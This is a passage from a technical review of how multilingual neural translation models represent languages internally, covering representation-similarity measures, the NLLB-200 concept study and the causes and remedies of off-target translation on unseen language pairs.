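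When the model translated into English, the encoder's representations of the source languages became more similar from layer to layer, though they were still far from aligned at the top layer. When it translated out of English, its representations of the same English sentences for different target languages became less similar from layer to layer. This was possible because the encoder received the target-language tag, as in Google's 2016 model.

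Kudugunta and colleagues also ran a version without averaging, treating every token as a separate data point. The English vectors again diverged through most of the encoder, but not at the top layer. The team suspected a flaw in the token-level method, but this is the one comparison in which tokens are easy to match, because both inputs contain the same English words. The divergence at the top layer is therefore less certain than it appears from the averaged scores.

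They also trained the finished model a little more on one language pair at a time and used SVCCA to compare each language's vectors before and after. Languages whose vectors changed more also lost more translation quality. Languages with plenty of training data, such as German and Chinese, barely changed, and relatives of the newly trained language were fairly stable too. Training on Nyanja was an exception because it damaged all the other languages about equally.

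The study compared representations only from translation into or out of English, which the model was trained on, so it did not test unseen pairs. If English vectors depend on the target language, Portuguese vectors may well change when the tag specifies a language that the model was never trained to translate Portuguese into.

### Does similarity predict better translation?

Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023) related the similarity between languages' representations to translation quality in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*. They trained a 93-million-parameter encoder-decoder on TED talks in 116 translation directions, all to or from English, and analysed translation from 52 languages into English.

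They found a neat way to avoid averaging over source tokens. For each test sentence, they ran the model on two source languages with the same English reference translation as the output. The two runs therefore had the same number of steps, and the context vectors at each step corresponded to the same English word. With $T$ steps per sentence, the similarity of languages A and B is the average cosine over all steps and sentences:

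$\text{xsim}(A, B) = \text{average over sentences of } \dfrac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(c_t^A, c_t^B)$

French and Portuguese reached 0.86, and Greek and French 0.78. To estimate how much a language could gain from the others, Stap and colleagues combined these similarities with BLEU scores from separate models, each trained on one language and English. If $\Delta(A, B)$ is the number of points by which B's model outscores A's, then A's representational transfer potential is

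$\text{RTP}(A) = \sum_{B} \dfrac{\Delta(A, B)}{\max |\Delta|} \, \text{xsim}(A, B)$

A language gets a high value if it resembles languages that translate better than it does. They compared this value with the BLEU points that each language gained or lost in the shared model. On the test set FLORES-101, the rank correlation was 0.77, and on a second test set, NTREX-128, it was 0.73. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis, gives the correlations for the separate ingredients on FLORES-101:

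| Predictor of the gain in BLEU | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| RTP | 0.77 |
| BLEU differences alone | 0.56 |
| Similarity alone | 0.28 |
| Difference in syntax | 0.14 |
| Distance in the family tree | −0.11 |

Similarity alone is a weak predictor, but adding it raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.77. Part of the 0.56 is built in, because A's separate BLEU score is subtracted both in $\Delta$ and in the gain. Languages that start low have more room to improve. Predictions for individual languages can be far off. Galician and Finnish had nearly the same RTP, 0.23 and 0.21, but Galician gained 16.8 BLEU points and Finnish only 3.8.

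Stap and colleagues also used RTP to choose training languages for Belarusian and Bengali, which had about 4,000 sentences each. They trained each one alongside the five languages that contributed most to its RTP, then alongside the five that contributed least, with equal amounts of data. These are the BLEU scores into English on TED talks:

| Trained with | Belarusian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| No other source language | 6.1 | 6.8 |
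| Five lowest contributors | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| Five highest contributors | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| All languages | 24.9 | 19.3 |

The choice made a difference of almost seven points. A linguist might have chosen just as well for Belarusian, though, since the top five languages were all Slavic. The list for Bengali was less obvious because it included Mongolian and Armenian alongside Hindi, Marathi and Urdu.

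Stap and colleagues tried to predict xsim, the similarity between two languages' representations inside the model, for all 1,326 pairs of source languages. Features of the training data predicted it better than linguistic distances did, and using both worked best. The most important predictor was how many English sentences the two languages' training sets had in common. The most important linguistic predictor was distance in the family tree. An auditor who finds that two languages have similar vectors should therefore check the training data before attributing the similarity to grammar.

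The best evidence that similarity affects quality comes from an experiment by Stap and colleagues, who changed similarity by adding a training objective that rewarded similar context vectors for translations of the same sentence. On FLORES-101, the languages with the least data gained an average of 1.8 BLEU points and those with a medium amount gained 1.0, while those with the most data lost 0.5. Training on the same grouped translations without the new objective made no significant difference, so the gain came from the objective. These results cover only translation into English on trained pairs.

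Stap's thesis also uses nearest-neighbour translation, in which a program stores vectors from known translations, each with the word that came next, and looks up similar vectors while translating a new sentence. For languages with little data, examples stored from a better-resourced source language helped more than the language's own small collection. This is more direct evidence than an SVCCA score that the languages' vectors are interchangeable, because the lookup applies no conversion between languages.

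The thesis's evidence for large language models is weaker. Stap fine-tuned Tower, a translation model built on Llama 2, on up to 132 directions and used SVCCA to compare its vectors with those of the original. The middle layers changed most, but the lowest average similarity was still 0.91. Stap also reports that the average distance within the cluster of translations into Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after the most varied training. But the distances within the cluster varied by almost 0.3 either way and appear to come from vectors reduced by t-SNE, which does not preserve distances.

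## How much of a representation is meaning and how much is language?

SVCCA and CKA ignore any constant offset between languages, but that offset may encode which language the input is in. If so, one could split each vector into a part for meaning and a part for language, and measure the size of each.

### The additive model

Let $e_{c,\ell}$ be the vector that a model computes for a word or sentence $c$ in language $\ell$. The additive model writes it as a sum:

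$e_{c,\ell} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + \lambda_\ell + \epsilon_{c,\ell}$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the vectors. The meaning part $\mu_c$ is the average of $c$'s vectors over all languages, minus $\bar{e}$. The language part $\lambda_\ell$ is the average of language $\ell$'s vectors, also minus $\bar{e}$. The remainder $\epsilon_{c,\ell}$ is what these averages don't account for. One can split any table of vectors this way, so the split is informative only if the remainder is small.

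Suppose two sentences have the meaning parts (1, 0) and (−1, 0), two languages have the language parts (0, 2) and (0, −2), and everything else is zero:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Sentence 2 | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

Every vector has a squared length of 5. Sentence 1 and its translation have a cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, while the two unrelated sentences of language A have a cosine of (−1 + 4)/5 = 0.6. Subtracting each language's mean leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in both languages, so translations now have a cosine of 1 and unrelated sentences have a cosine of −1.

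Meaning contributes 1 of the total squared length of 5 and language contributes 4, so meaning accounts for 20% of the variance and language for 80%.

Translation retrieval would still be perfect without any subtraction. Sentence 1 in language A has a cosine of −0.6 with its translation and −1 with the other sentence in language B. All the candidates are in language B, so the gap between the languages affects them equally. A model can therefore have a large language part and still do well on retrieval.

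The representations in real models reflect both meaning and language. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, had the language model Llama 2 condense sentences in 18 languages into single vectors. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence's vector was closer to that of an unrelated sentence in the same language than to that of its translation. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on two models that process both images and text. Retrieval from English into other languages was correct about 97% of the time in one and 96% in the other, and subtracting each language's mean vector raised both above 99.9%.

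### Vectors in a narrow cone

The overall average $\bar{e}$ can distort cosines too, because a large coordinate that all vectors share makes them point in nearly the same direction. If every vector in the example had a third coordinate of 10, translations would have a cosine of 0.92 and unrelated sentences in the same language would have a cosine of 0.98.

Researchers use the term anisotropy for this crowding of representations into a narrow cone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a hypothetical model in which two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.99. In that model, a cosine of 0.99 between two related words would be unremarkable. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average for random words from the score.

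Another remedy is to correct the vectors themselves. Centring subtracts $\bar{e}$, which would delete the third coordinate in the example. Often a few directions still dominate, and principal component analysis (PCA) can find them. It ranks perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ by how much the vectors vary along them. Deleting the top $k$ gives

$x' = (x - \bar{e}) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( u_j^\top (x - \bar{e}) \right) u_j$

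Mu and Viswanath introduced this combination in 2018 as "all-but-the-top". According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), they found that the dominant directions encode a word's frequency rather than its meaning. In multilingual data, these directions may also encode which language a word belongs to. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), the top two directions separated English words from Japanese ones.

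Crowding varies by model. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that the top ten directions accounted for only 17% to 24% of the variance in BERT. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reported that a single direction accounted for 89.6% of the variance in one layer of gemma3-4b.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested the correction on nine models with crowded vectors. Deleting the top ten directions raised cosine's average rank correlation on the test data from 0.324 to 0.417, while deleting ten random directions made little difference. But in models with less crowded vectors, the top directions carried useful information. Anyone who deletes top directions should report how many they deleted ($k$) and check whether the conclusion changes with that number.

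### Is the language part a constant shift?

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tested the additive idea on multilingual BERT and on XLM-R, a similar model trained on more text. They used 3,000 sentences in six languages and compared three versions of the vectors: unchanged, with each language's mean subtracted, and converted by a linear map fitted on a small set of translations.

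| Retrieval accuracy | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Language means subtracted | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Fitted linear map | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Subtraction helped, but the linear map, which can also rotate and stretch, helped much more. So the languages differ by more than a constant shift.

Libovický and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the language of a text from its vector. If language only shifted vectors by a constant amount, subtracting each language's mean vector should reduce a linear classifier to guessing. With older word vectors, which are the same in every context, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance for 44 languages. With multilingual BERT and 73 languages, it fell only from 96.0% to 85.3%.

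Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, measured how languages' vectors differ besides their means. For each of 88 languages in XLM-R, they found a subspace, the set of directions along which that language's vectors mostly vary. The median subspace had 335 of the 768 dimensions. When they projected one language's vectors onto another language's subspace, discarding everything outside it, the model's predictions became much worse. But when they first shifted the subspace to pass through the original language's mean, the damage in the middle layers was only moderate. From the sixth to the eleventh layer, the subspaces otherwise differed on average by a rotation of less than five degrees and a stretch of less than 1.6 times.

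Chang and colleagues also shifted the vectors by the difference between two language means and set their components outside the target language's subspace to that language's mean. The share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. This shows that the language part of a representation affects what the model writes, though the count doesn't measure whether the tokens made sense.

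Language is no easier to remove from large language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) studied four of them, using maths problems in eleven languages, and estimated the ten directions along which the languages' mean vectors differed most. In the layers where these directions captured least, they accounted for only 24% to 45% of the squared difference between translations. Punglia and colleagues then deleted these directions. In three models, the accuracy of a classifier trained before the deletion fell to between 24% and 36%, but a new classifier trained on the edited vectors still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

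A deletion that works for some languages may fail for others. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* describes a method for erasing whatever a linear classifier could use to identify the language. Afterward, language-identification accuracy was clearly lower for the languages used to fit the method but still near 100% for the rest. Lin and colleagues, however, fitted their deletion on 15 languages and tested it on retrieving translations between English and more than 200 other languages. It raised the average score on one test set from 25 to 49. These results are compatible because translations can still be matched if the remaining language information is too weak to interfere.

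### 101 concepts in 135 languages

Unlike these models, NLLB-200 is a dedicated translation model. In *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, Mathewson (2026) applied the additive model to the encoder of NLLB-200's distilled 600-million-parameter version, which Meta trained to imitate a larger model.

The concepts came from the Swadesh list, a set of basic meanings such as "water", "night" and "louse" that the linguist Morris Swadesh compiled in the 1950s. Languages rarely borrow words for these meanings, so the list is useful for tracing how languages are related. It has no single version, and the database *Concepticon* links more than 300 concept lists, many of them called Swadesh lists. Mathewson used 101 concepts in 135 languages and averaged the final-layer vectors of each word's tokens.

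The encoder received each word either alone or in the frame "I saw a … near the river". The paper's first version, from March 2026, said the frame was translated into each language. According to the later revision, the frame stayed in English, so the Portuguese input for "water" would have been "I saw a água near the river".

| Share of variance | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
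| Isolated words | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Words in the English frame | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

Chance cannot explain these figures. Random vectors in a table of this size would give concept and language less than 1% each.

The drop in the language share from 25.7% to 3.8% is much less impressive than it looks, because all 135 translations of a word had the same English surroundings in the frame, which alone would make their vectors more similar. Isolated words are also unnatural, because the language tag makes up much of their context and may have an unusually large influence. Neither row shows the language share in ordinary Portuguese or Japanese sentences, and Mathewson recommends repeating the analysis on them.

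The shares also depend on which words and languages are sampled. The names of a hundred kinds of fish would differ less in meaning than "night" and "louse" do, so a list of them would probably have a smaller concept share. A sample of closely related languages would probably have a smaller language share. So it would be wrong to say that 44.7% of NLLB-200's representations is meaning.

Mathewson's other measure divides the average cosine distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A ratio of 1 would mean that translations are no closer than unrelated words. Subtracting the language means raised the ratio from 1.15 to 2.46 for isolated words and from 2.25 to 2.69 for words in the frame. The project's website, *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, had predicted that subtraction would at least double the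 ratio, which happened only for the isolated words.

For 39 of the languages, Mathewson measured the average cosine between translations at each of the encoder's twelve layers. It rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last. Mathewson attributes the fall to grammatical details of verbs and pronouns that the decoder needs. The last layer's value matches the average for the full set of languages before correction for anisotropy (0.80), not the average after centring and deleting the top three directions (0.58), so the layer curve seems to use uncorrected cosines. Vectors crowding into a cone could therefore account for some of the rise. The ratio of distances increased sharply around the seventh layer, and it is less vulnerable to crowding because crowding shrinks both distances.

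The correction hardly affected which concepts were most similar across languages. Deleting anywhere from zero to ten directions gave almost the same ranking, with correlations above 0.98. "Night" came first and "louse" last, and words for people and nature scored higher than pronouns.

Shared spelling can produce high similarity too. International words such as "telephone" and "coffee" had an average similarity of 0.89 before correction, compared with 0.80 for the Swadesh words. Within the Swadesh list, however, spelling similarity explained only about 1% of the differences between concepts, at least among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

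These results come from one distilled model, and Mathewson excluded six languages whose vectors were outliers. The 40 languages with the most resources fitted the common pattern better than the other 95, so the averages probably overstate how well the pattern fits the languages that an auditor would worry about most.

### Word distances, shared words and colours

Mathewson compared the vectors with the Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP), a database of basic word lists in a simplified phonetic script. The distance between two words is the number of sounds that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. In ordinary spelling, for example, Portuguese "noite" and Spanish "noche" differ in two letters of five, a distance of 0.4. Averaging these distances over the word list gives the distance between two languages.

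Across 88 languages, the rank correlation between these distances and distances in the encoder was 0.13 for framed words and 0.24 for isolated ones. The website had predicted more than 0.3. The average hides a large difference between close and distant relatives:

| Pairs of languages | Rank correlation with ASJP |
|---|---|
| Same subfamily | 0.65 |
| Different branches of Indo-European | 0.10 |
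| Unrelated families | 0.04 |

More than 80% of the pairs are unrelated, and nearly all of these have close to the maximum ASJP distance, so there is little variation for the encoder to match. Within subfamilies the match is good, and it was still about 0.6 for the 53 pairs written in different scripts, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation. The match doesn't show that the model reconstructed a family tree, because related languages also tend to have similar grammar and training texts.

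CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, records which meanings share a word. For example, languages in 48 families use one word for both "hand" and "arm". Mathewson compared all 5,050 pairs of the 101 concepts and found that pairs sharing a word in at least three language families had more similar vectors than other pairs.

Part of this gap is trivial, because in a language with one word for "hand" and "arm", both concepts enter the encoder as the same input. Mathewson repeated the comparison using only languages with separate words for the two, and the gap was still 1.4 standard deviations. The encoder evidently places related meanings close together. But "hand" and "arm" also appear in similar sentences within a language, so a model trained on a single language might do the same and would be a useful comparison.

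The colour result is the most striking but also the least secure. Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 that languages acquire basic colour words in a fixed order, starting with black and white, then red, and ending with words such as purple, pink and orange. Mathewson ran a PCA on eleven colour words and found that the strongest direction put them in nearly this order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in the frame and 0.91 for isolated words.

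The correlation rests on only eleven points, and the early colours are probably also the more common words. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* found word frequency in the top two directions of BERT and XLNet, so frequency could plausibly explain the correlation here. Controlling for word length, which is only a rough substitute for frequency, reduced the correlation to 0.70. Languages without a basic word for pink may also use a loanword or a phrase, which would set the late colours apart for reasons unrelated to how people perceive or name colour.

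### What could the remainder contain?

The additive model leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained in both of Mathewson's conditions. Some of this probably reflects real differences in meaning between languages. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023) found that concrete concepts correspond one-to-one across languages more often than abstract ones, but even concrete words can differ. Yoruba "irun" means both "hair" and "wool", so its vector could reasonably lie between the two, and the additive model would count the difference as unexplained variance.

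Ambiguity in a single language has the same effect. English "bark" can mean the covering of a tree or the sound a dog makes, while a translation may have only one of these senses. Grammar could also contribute, since a verb form may mark person or tense in one language and not in another. Tokenization could contribute too, because the average of the vectors for four word fragments may carry less detail than the vector for one whole word. Related languages may also share quirks for particular words, and the model has no term for these quirks.

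Mathewson shows that the remainder isn't just noise by comparing the remainders for two concepts in the same language. For related pairs, such as "man" and "woman", the remainders had an average cosine of 0.17 in the frame and 0.23 for isolated words. For unrelated pairs, such as "tree" and "red", the average was about zero. Each of the 15 related pairs scored higher than any of the seven unrelated pairs. So a language that shifts "man" from its expected position tends to shift "woman" in a similar direction. This fits the small rotations that Chang and colleagues found in XLM-R.

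An earlier version of this test was misleading. It compared the difference between two concepts' vectors across languages and found an average cosine of 0.84 with the overall direction. But subtracting two vectors from the same language cancels the language part:

$e_{b,\ell} - e_{a,\ell} = (\mu_b - \mu_a) + (\epsilon_{b,\ell} - \epsilon_{a,\ell})$

If $a$ and $b$ are far apart in meaning, the first bracket dominates and the score is high, even for "tree" and "red". Comparing the remainders directly avoids this problem.

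Each condition has only one vector per concept and language, so a particular remainder could reflect either a lasting difference between languages or an accident such as a poor translation. Testing each word in several natural sentences would help distinguish these. If the remainder for "irun" stayed the same across sentences, it would probably be due to the word, and if it varied, it would probably be due to the context.

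The size of the remainder is also a poor measure of its importance for translation. A direction with little variance could encode the distinction between singular and plural, and the decoder might depend on that direction. Mathewson didn't translate anything or compare trained pairs with unseen ones. The encoder's vectors alone could not have distinguished the two, because NLLB-200 gives the target-language tag only to the decoder.

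## Why is translation worse on unseen pairs, and does the cause show inside the model?

A common failure on unseen pairs is off-target translation, where the output is in the wrong language. A model asked to translate a French sentence into German may write English or repeat the French. Researchers usually measure this by running a language-identification program over the output. The model can also write German that mistranslates the sentence. Both errors lower the translation score, but they may have different causes.

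### Wrong language or wrong meaning

Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied an encoder-decoder trained on English paired with ten other languages. In twelve unseen directions, 22.9% of its translations were off-target, meaning they were in the wrong language. Of all translations, 15.0% were wrongly in English, 6.8% were in the source language and 1.1% were in some other wrong language. The 1.1% is close to the error rate of the language identification program.

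The outputs in the source language were mostly copies. From French to German, their average BLEU against the French input was 85. The outputs in English were real translations. They scored 26.9 against English references, while the same model scored 34.9 on the same sentences when English was requested. So the encoder had captured most of the meaning of these sentences, and the main error was the choice of language.

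COMET may give a high score to an English sentence when the reference is German, while BLEU gives it almost nothing. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) gives the example of a model producing Russian when asked for Ukrainian, and *AfriScience-MT* (2026) suggests that COMET may have given high scores to fluent off-target output in its tests on African languages. An audit that uses COMET should therefore also report off-target rates, or score off-target translations as zero.

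### Ignoring the language tag

One likely cause is the shortcut described earlier, in which a model trained only on pairs with English translates any non-English input into English, whatever language is requested. This rule works on all the training data but fails on unseen pairs.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation by changing the central language. They built six training sets from the same six languages, each with a million sentence pairs between one central language and each of the other five. Their encoder-decoders had the source tag in the encoder and the target tag in the decoder, like NLLB-200. They trained one set of models from scratch and another starting from mBART50, a model that had already learned to restore corrupted sentences in 50 languages. These are the off-target rates on unseen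 pairs:

| Central language | From scratch | Starting from mBART50 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 36.2% | 94.8% |
| German | 8.1% | 95.4% |
| French | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| Romanian | 23.6% | 72.6% |
| Japanese | 23.5% | 49.7% |
| Chinese | 4.3% | 21.3% |

Nearly all of the off-target output was in whichever language was central. In the German-centred model, for instance, the off-target rate was 8.1%, of which 7.7 points were German. So the English output in other studies comes from the training data, not from anything special about English. But the shortcut doesn't explain why the off-target rate varies from 4% to 36% with the same amount of data.

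Pretraining slightly improved translation on the trained pairs but made it much worse on the unseen ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to write in the language of the input as a shortcut when it restores sentences. This shortcut also doesn't depend on the tag, so it may easily turn into the habit of always writing the central language. When they gave the English-centred models French sentences with a German tag, the model trained from scratch wrote German 60% of the time and English 40%. The pretrained model always wrote English, even when the tag was French.

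The pretrained model had been able to do better earlier in training. After 300 steps, it translated a French sentence about the northern lights into Chinese, although it mistranslated "northern lights" as "sunset". After 700 steps, it responded to the same request with an English sentence about "boring auroras", and its output was still English at the end of training. The model trained from scratch also had its lowest off-target rate early, at step 600, but that is weaker evidence because its Chinese output was then just one repeated character.

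The best evidence for the shortcut is that removing it from the training data improves translation on unseen pairs. Wang and colleagues left out all examples translating into the central language for the last 10,000 of 100,000 training steps. Averaged over the six training sets, the off-target rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2% in the models trained from scratch, and BLEU on unseen pairs rose from 21.0 to 25.2. In the pretrained models, the off-target rate fell from 59.3% to 2.3% and BLEU rose from 11.2 to 25.3. BLEU on trained pairs fell by about half a point. With pretraining, most of the problem remained when even 0.1% of the omitted examples were kept.

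### Translating a sentence into itself

Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, looked for the cause in the encoder's vectors. They studied encoder-decoders with Google's tag placement, which gives the target-language tag to the encoder. The encoder could therefore start turning a German sentence into something English-like before the decoder writes a word. Testing for this requires some idea of what an English-like representation is.

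Their reference point is the identity pair, a sentence translated into its own language. They put an English tag in front of an English sentence and recorded the encoder's vectors. The models did well on identity pairs despite never having trained on them. On Europarl-15, a collection of parliamentary text in 15 languages, English→English scored 73.49 BLEU, compared with 44.04 for German→English. The models reproduced short sentences exactly and changed a few words in long ones. The reference point is less reliable for some languages. On TED-19, a collection of talks, Turkish→Turkish scored only 36.58.

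The team then compared the vectors in three ways, using SVCCA. With English and German as the example, the comparisons are:

| Compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| English→English with German→English | Source language |
| English→English with English→German | Target tag |
| English→English with German→German | Both |

The similarity in the first row rose from layer to layer and was the highest of the three in the top two of the six encoder layers. There, a German sentence tagged for English was closer to its English translation tagged for English than that English sentence was to itself with a German tag, even though the two inputs in the second row differ only in the tag. Encoders with eight and ten layers gave the same pattern. The scores can't be compared with those of Kudugunta and colleagues because Qu and colleagues computed a correlation for each sentence and then averaged, instead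 of comparing whole tables of sentences.

This result helps settle a disagreement about how encoders arrange sentences. Some researchers found that encoders bring different languages together, and concluded that a good encoder is language-neutral. Others, including Kudugunta and colleagues, found that encoders sort sentences by target language. The first group had typically compared several source languages translated into the same target, while the second had compared one source language translated into several targets. Both patterns appear if the encoder places each sentence in a region for its target language and keeps translations of each other close together within that region.

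Qu and colleagues go further and argue that the encoder has no general cross-lingual state. Their evidence is thin. They plotted the token vectors of one sentence in several languages and measured the spread of tokens with the same meaning. The spread was 1.45 before the encoder. After it, the spread was 0.09 when all the inputs had an English target tag and 0.13 when each had the tag of its own language. If these figures are comparable, most of the alignment happens even when the target languages differ.

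On unseen pairs, the encoder's output seems to move only part of the way to the target language's region. In t-SNE plots of that output, identity pairs formed a separate region for each language, and so did translations out of English. Unseen pairs were mixed together around the translations into English. For a Dutch sentence tagged for Portuguese, the decoder would then receive vectors that still partly resemble those of a sentence being translated into English. One would expect this from the shortcut, though t-SNE can't show how far apart the regions really are.

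A language may need to appear as both a source and a target in training for this pattern to be clear. When the team retrained a model with Italian only as a source and Dutch only as a target, the target tag still had its effect, but the source language left a stronger trace.

### Pushing the vectors towards the target language

If vectors that stop short cause bad translations, pushing them further should help. Qu and colleagues tried this with two changes. The first gives each target language $\ell$ a learned vector $e_\ell$ and adds it to the vector $h_i$ of every source token in the fifth of the six encoder layers:

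$\hat{h}_i = h_i + e_\ell$

The addition affects only 128 of the 512 coordinates, to leave room for the meaning. The second change is an extra training objective in a low decoder layer. It takes the averaged vector of one translation, another with the same target language, and up to 30 with different target languages. If $s^+$ is the cosine with the same-language example and $s_k^-$ are the cosines with the others, training minimizes

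$-\log \dfrac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_k e^{s_k^-}}$

so vectors for the same target language move together and those for different target languages move apart. The table gives BLEU on unseen pairs, with off-target rates in brackets. OPUS-100 is a collection of mixed and rather noisy text in about 100 languages.

| | Europarl-15 | TED-19 | OPUS-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 24.65 (1.3%) | 11.98 (4.1%) | 5.04 (70.4%) |
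| Language vector in the encoder | 26.09 (0.7%) | 13.20 (3.7%) | 7.92 (50.1%) |
| Extra objective in the decoder | 25.71 (0.8%) | 12.12 (3.9%) | 5.11 (68.5%) |
| Both | 26.20 (0.7%) | 13.31 (3.7%) | 7.97 (55.1%) |

Scores on trained pairs hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the encoder, as expected from the team's explanation. The gains also correlated with an SVCCA-based measure of entanglement with English. On Europarl-15, the correlation averaged 0.77 across the non-English target languages and was roughly zero for English.

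On Europarl-15, translating into the wrong language can explain very little of the gap on unseen pairs. The unchanged model scored 37.49 from English into the same 14 languages, almost 13 points higher than on unseen pairs, but only 1.3% of its unseen translations were off-target. Part of the gap probably exists because English was in every training example and the encoder handles it best. The rest comes mostly from worse translations in the right language. Entanglement with English explains only a small part of that, at least as far as the two changes correct it, since together they recovered 1.55 points.

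Among existing models, the two changes helped most where the training data made the shortcut likely. When the team fine-tuned M2M-100, a Meta translator that had trained on many pairs without English, the changes added only about 0.2 BLEU on non-English pairs compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For mBART50, they raised BLEU on unseen pairs from 5.58 to 9.55.

### When only the decoder receives the target tag

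This account cannot apply directly to NLLB-200 or M2M-100, because their encoders don't receive the target tag. Qu and colleagues confirmed this for M2M-100 by showing that the encoder's vectors for the same sentence with two different target languages had an SVCCA score of exactly 100%. In the first decoder layer, the vectors for Hebrew→Japanese and Japanese→Japanese were 99.8% similar, compared with about 92% when the target languages differed. The near-perfect match is weak evidence that the decoder sorts by target language, because the team had fed it the same Japanese reference translation in both cases.

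The kind of off-target error depends on the tag placement too. *LCS* counted the output languages on unseen pairs for models trained on OPUS-100, before and after removing examples whose target sentence was in the wrong language:

| Placement and data | Right language | Source language | English | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in encoder, original data | 44.4% | 38.7% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Target in encoder, cleaned data | 81.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
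| Source in encoder, target in decoder, original data | 14.1% | 0.4% | 72.5% | 13.0% |
| Source in encoder, target in decoder, cleaned data | 28.8% | 0.4% | 57.6% | 13.3% |

Most of the copying came from bad data when the target tag was in the encoder. With the tag in the decoder, cleaning the data helped much less, and more than half of the output was still English. *LCS* criticises the encoder placement for causing copying, but that placement also had the higher BLEU score on all three of the paper's data sets.

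Wu and colleagues had found a similar difference in 2021. On IWSLT17, 9% of translations for unseen pairs were off-target with Google's tag placement and 49% with NLLB-200's. On the much larger Europarl, the rates were 1% and 2%. Adding a source tag next to the target tag in the encoder raised the rates to 94% on IWSLT17 and 80% on Europarl. This fits the shortcut explanation, since a source tag identifies the input language.

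*LCS* split translations into five-word stretches and identified the language of each. With the target-language tag in the decoder, the share in the right language fell by about 20 percentage points from the start of the translation to the end, and the share in English rose by about as much. With the tag in the encoder, the language stayed much more stable. The decoder's tag is one token at the start of a growing text, so its influence may weaken as more words follow. A tag in the encoder can change the vector of every source token, and the decoder attends to those vectors at each step.

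*LCS* also measured the similarity between source and target languages in a six-layer encoder. With both placements, the similarity rose up to the fifth layer and fell in the sixth, much as Mathewson found for the last layer of NLLB-200. According to *LCS*, the fall has different causes, because the top layer becomes specific to the target language if the encoder has information about it, and to the source language otherwise.

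The remedy in *LCS* resembles Qu and colleagues'. It adds the target tag's vector to every token in the top two encoder layers, keeps a source tag at the bottom and puts a target tag in the decoder. On the original OPUS-100 data, this raised output in the right language from 44.4% to 85.4%, and BLEU on unseen pairs from 7.29 to 15.22. BLEU rose less on the cleaned data, from 12.65 to 15.58. Just hiding the target tag from the lower four layers reduced copying to 13.0% on the original data but raised English output to 25.6%, so the stronger signal at the top seems necessary.

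### How an English sentence wins

The decoder's probabilities show how an off-target translation comes about. Translators usually use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and extends them all. Yang and colleagues followed the search for a German translation of "Nous avons maintenant une excellente relation" ("We now have an excellent relationship"). These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, so values closer to zero are better:

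| Candidate | First word | Remaining tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, "Wir haben jetzt…" | −1.10 | −4.63 | −5.73 |
| English, "We now have…" | −3.58 | −2.12 | −5.70 |

The model gave "Wir" a probability of 33% and "We" only 3%. But the rest of the English sentence had a probability of 12% after "We", while the rest of the German sentence had only 1% after "Wir". With five candidates, the search dropped the English sentence early and the output was German. With twenty, the search kept the English sentence, which won because its overall probability was slightly higher.

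This explains why searching through more candidates increases off-target output. From German to French, the off-target rate rose from 23.1% with five candidates to 41.4% with twenty. The tag mainly affects the first word, and after that the model continues more confidently in a language it has often produced from this kind of input.

One can correct this without retraining. Yang and colleagues ranked the partial translations by

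$\log p_{\text{translator}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{identifier}}$

where the second probability comes from a language-identification program and is the probability that the text so far is in the requested language. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.9 on the first data set. There the average off-target rate fell from 22.9% to 7.7%, and from German to French, BLEU rose from 17.3 to 20.7. The vectors and the weights of the translator were the same as before, so they already contained what these better translations needed. On OPUS-100, however, the off-target rate fell from 65.8% to 25.3% and BLEU rose by less than a point, to 6.18. Most of the translations rescued there were evidently in the right language but still poor. The method also made translation between 3.5 and 7.5 times slower.

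### The same failure in newer translators

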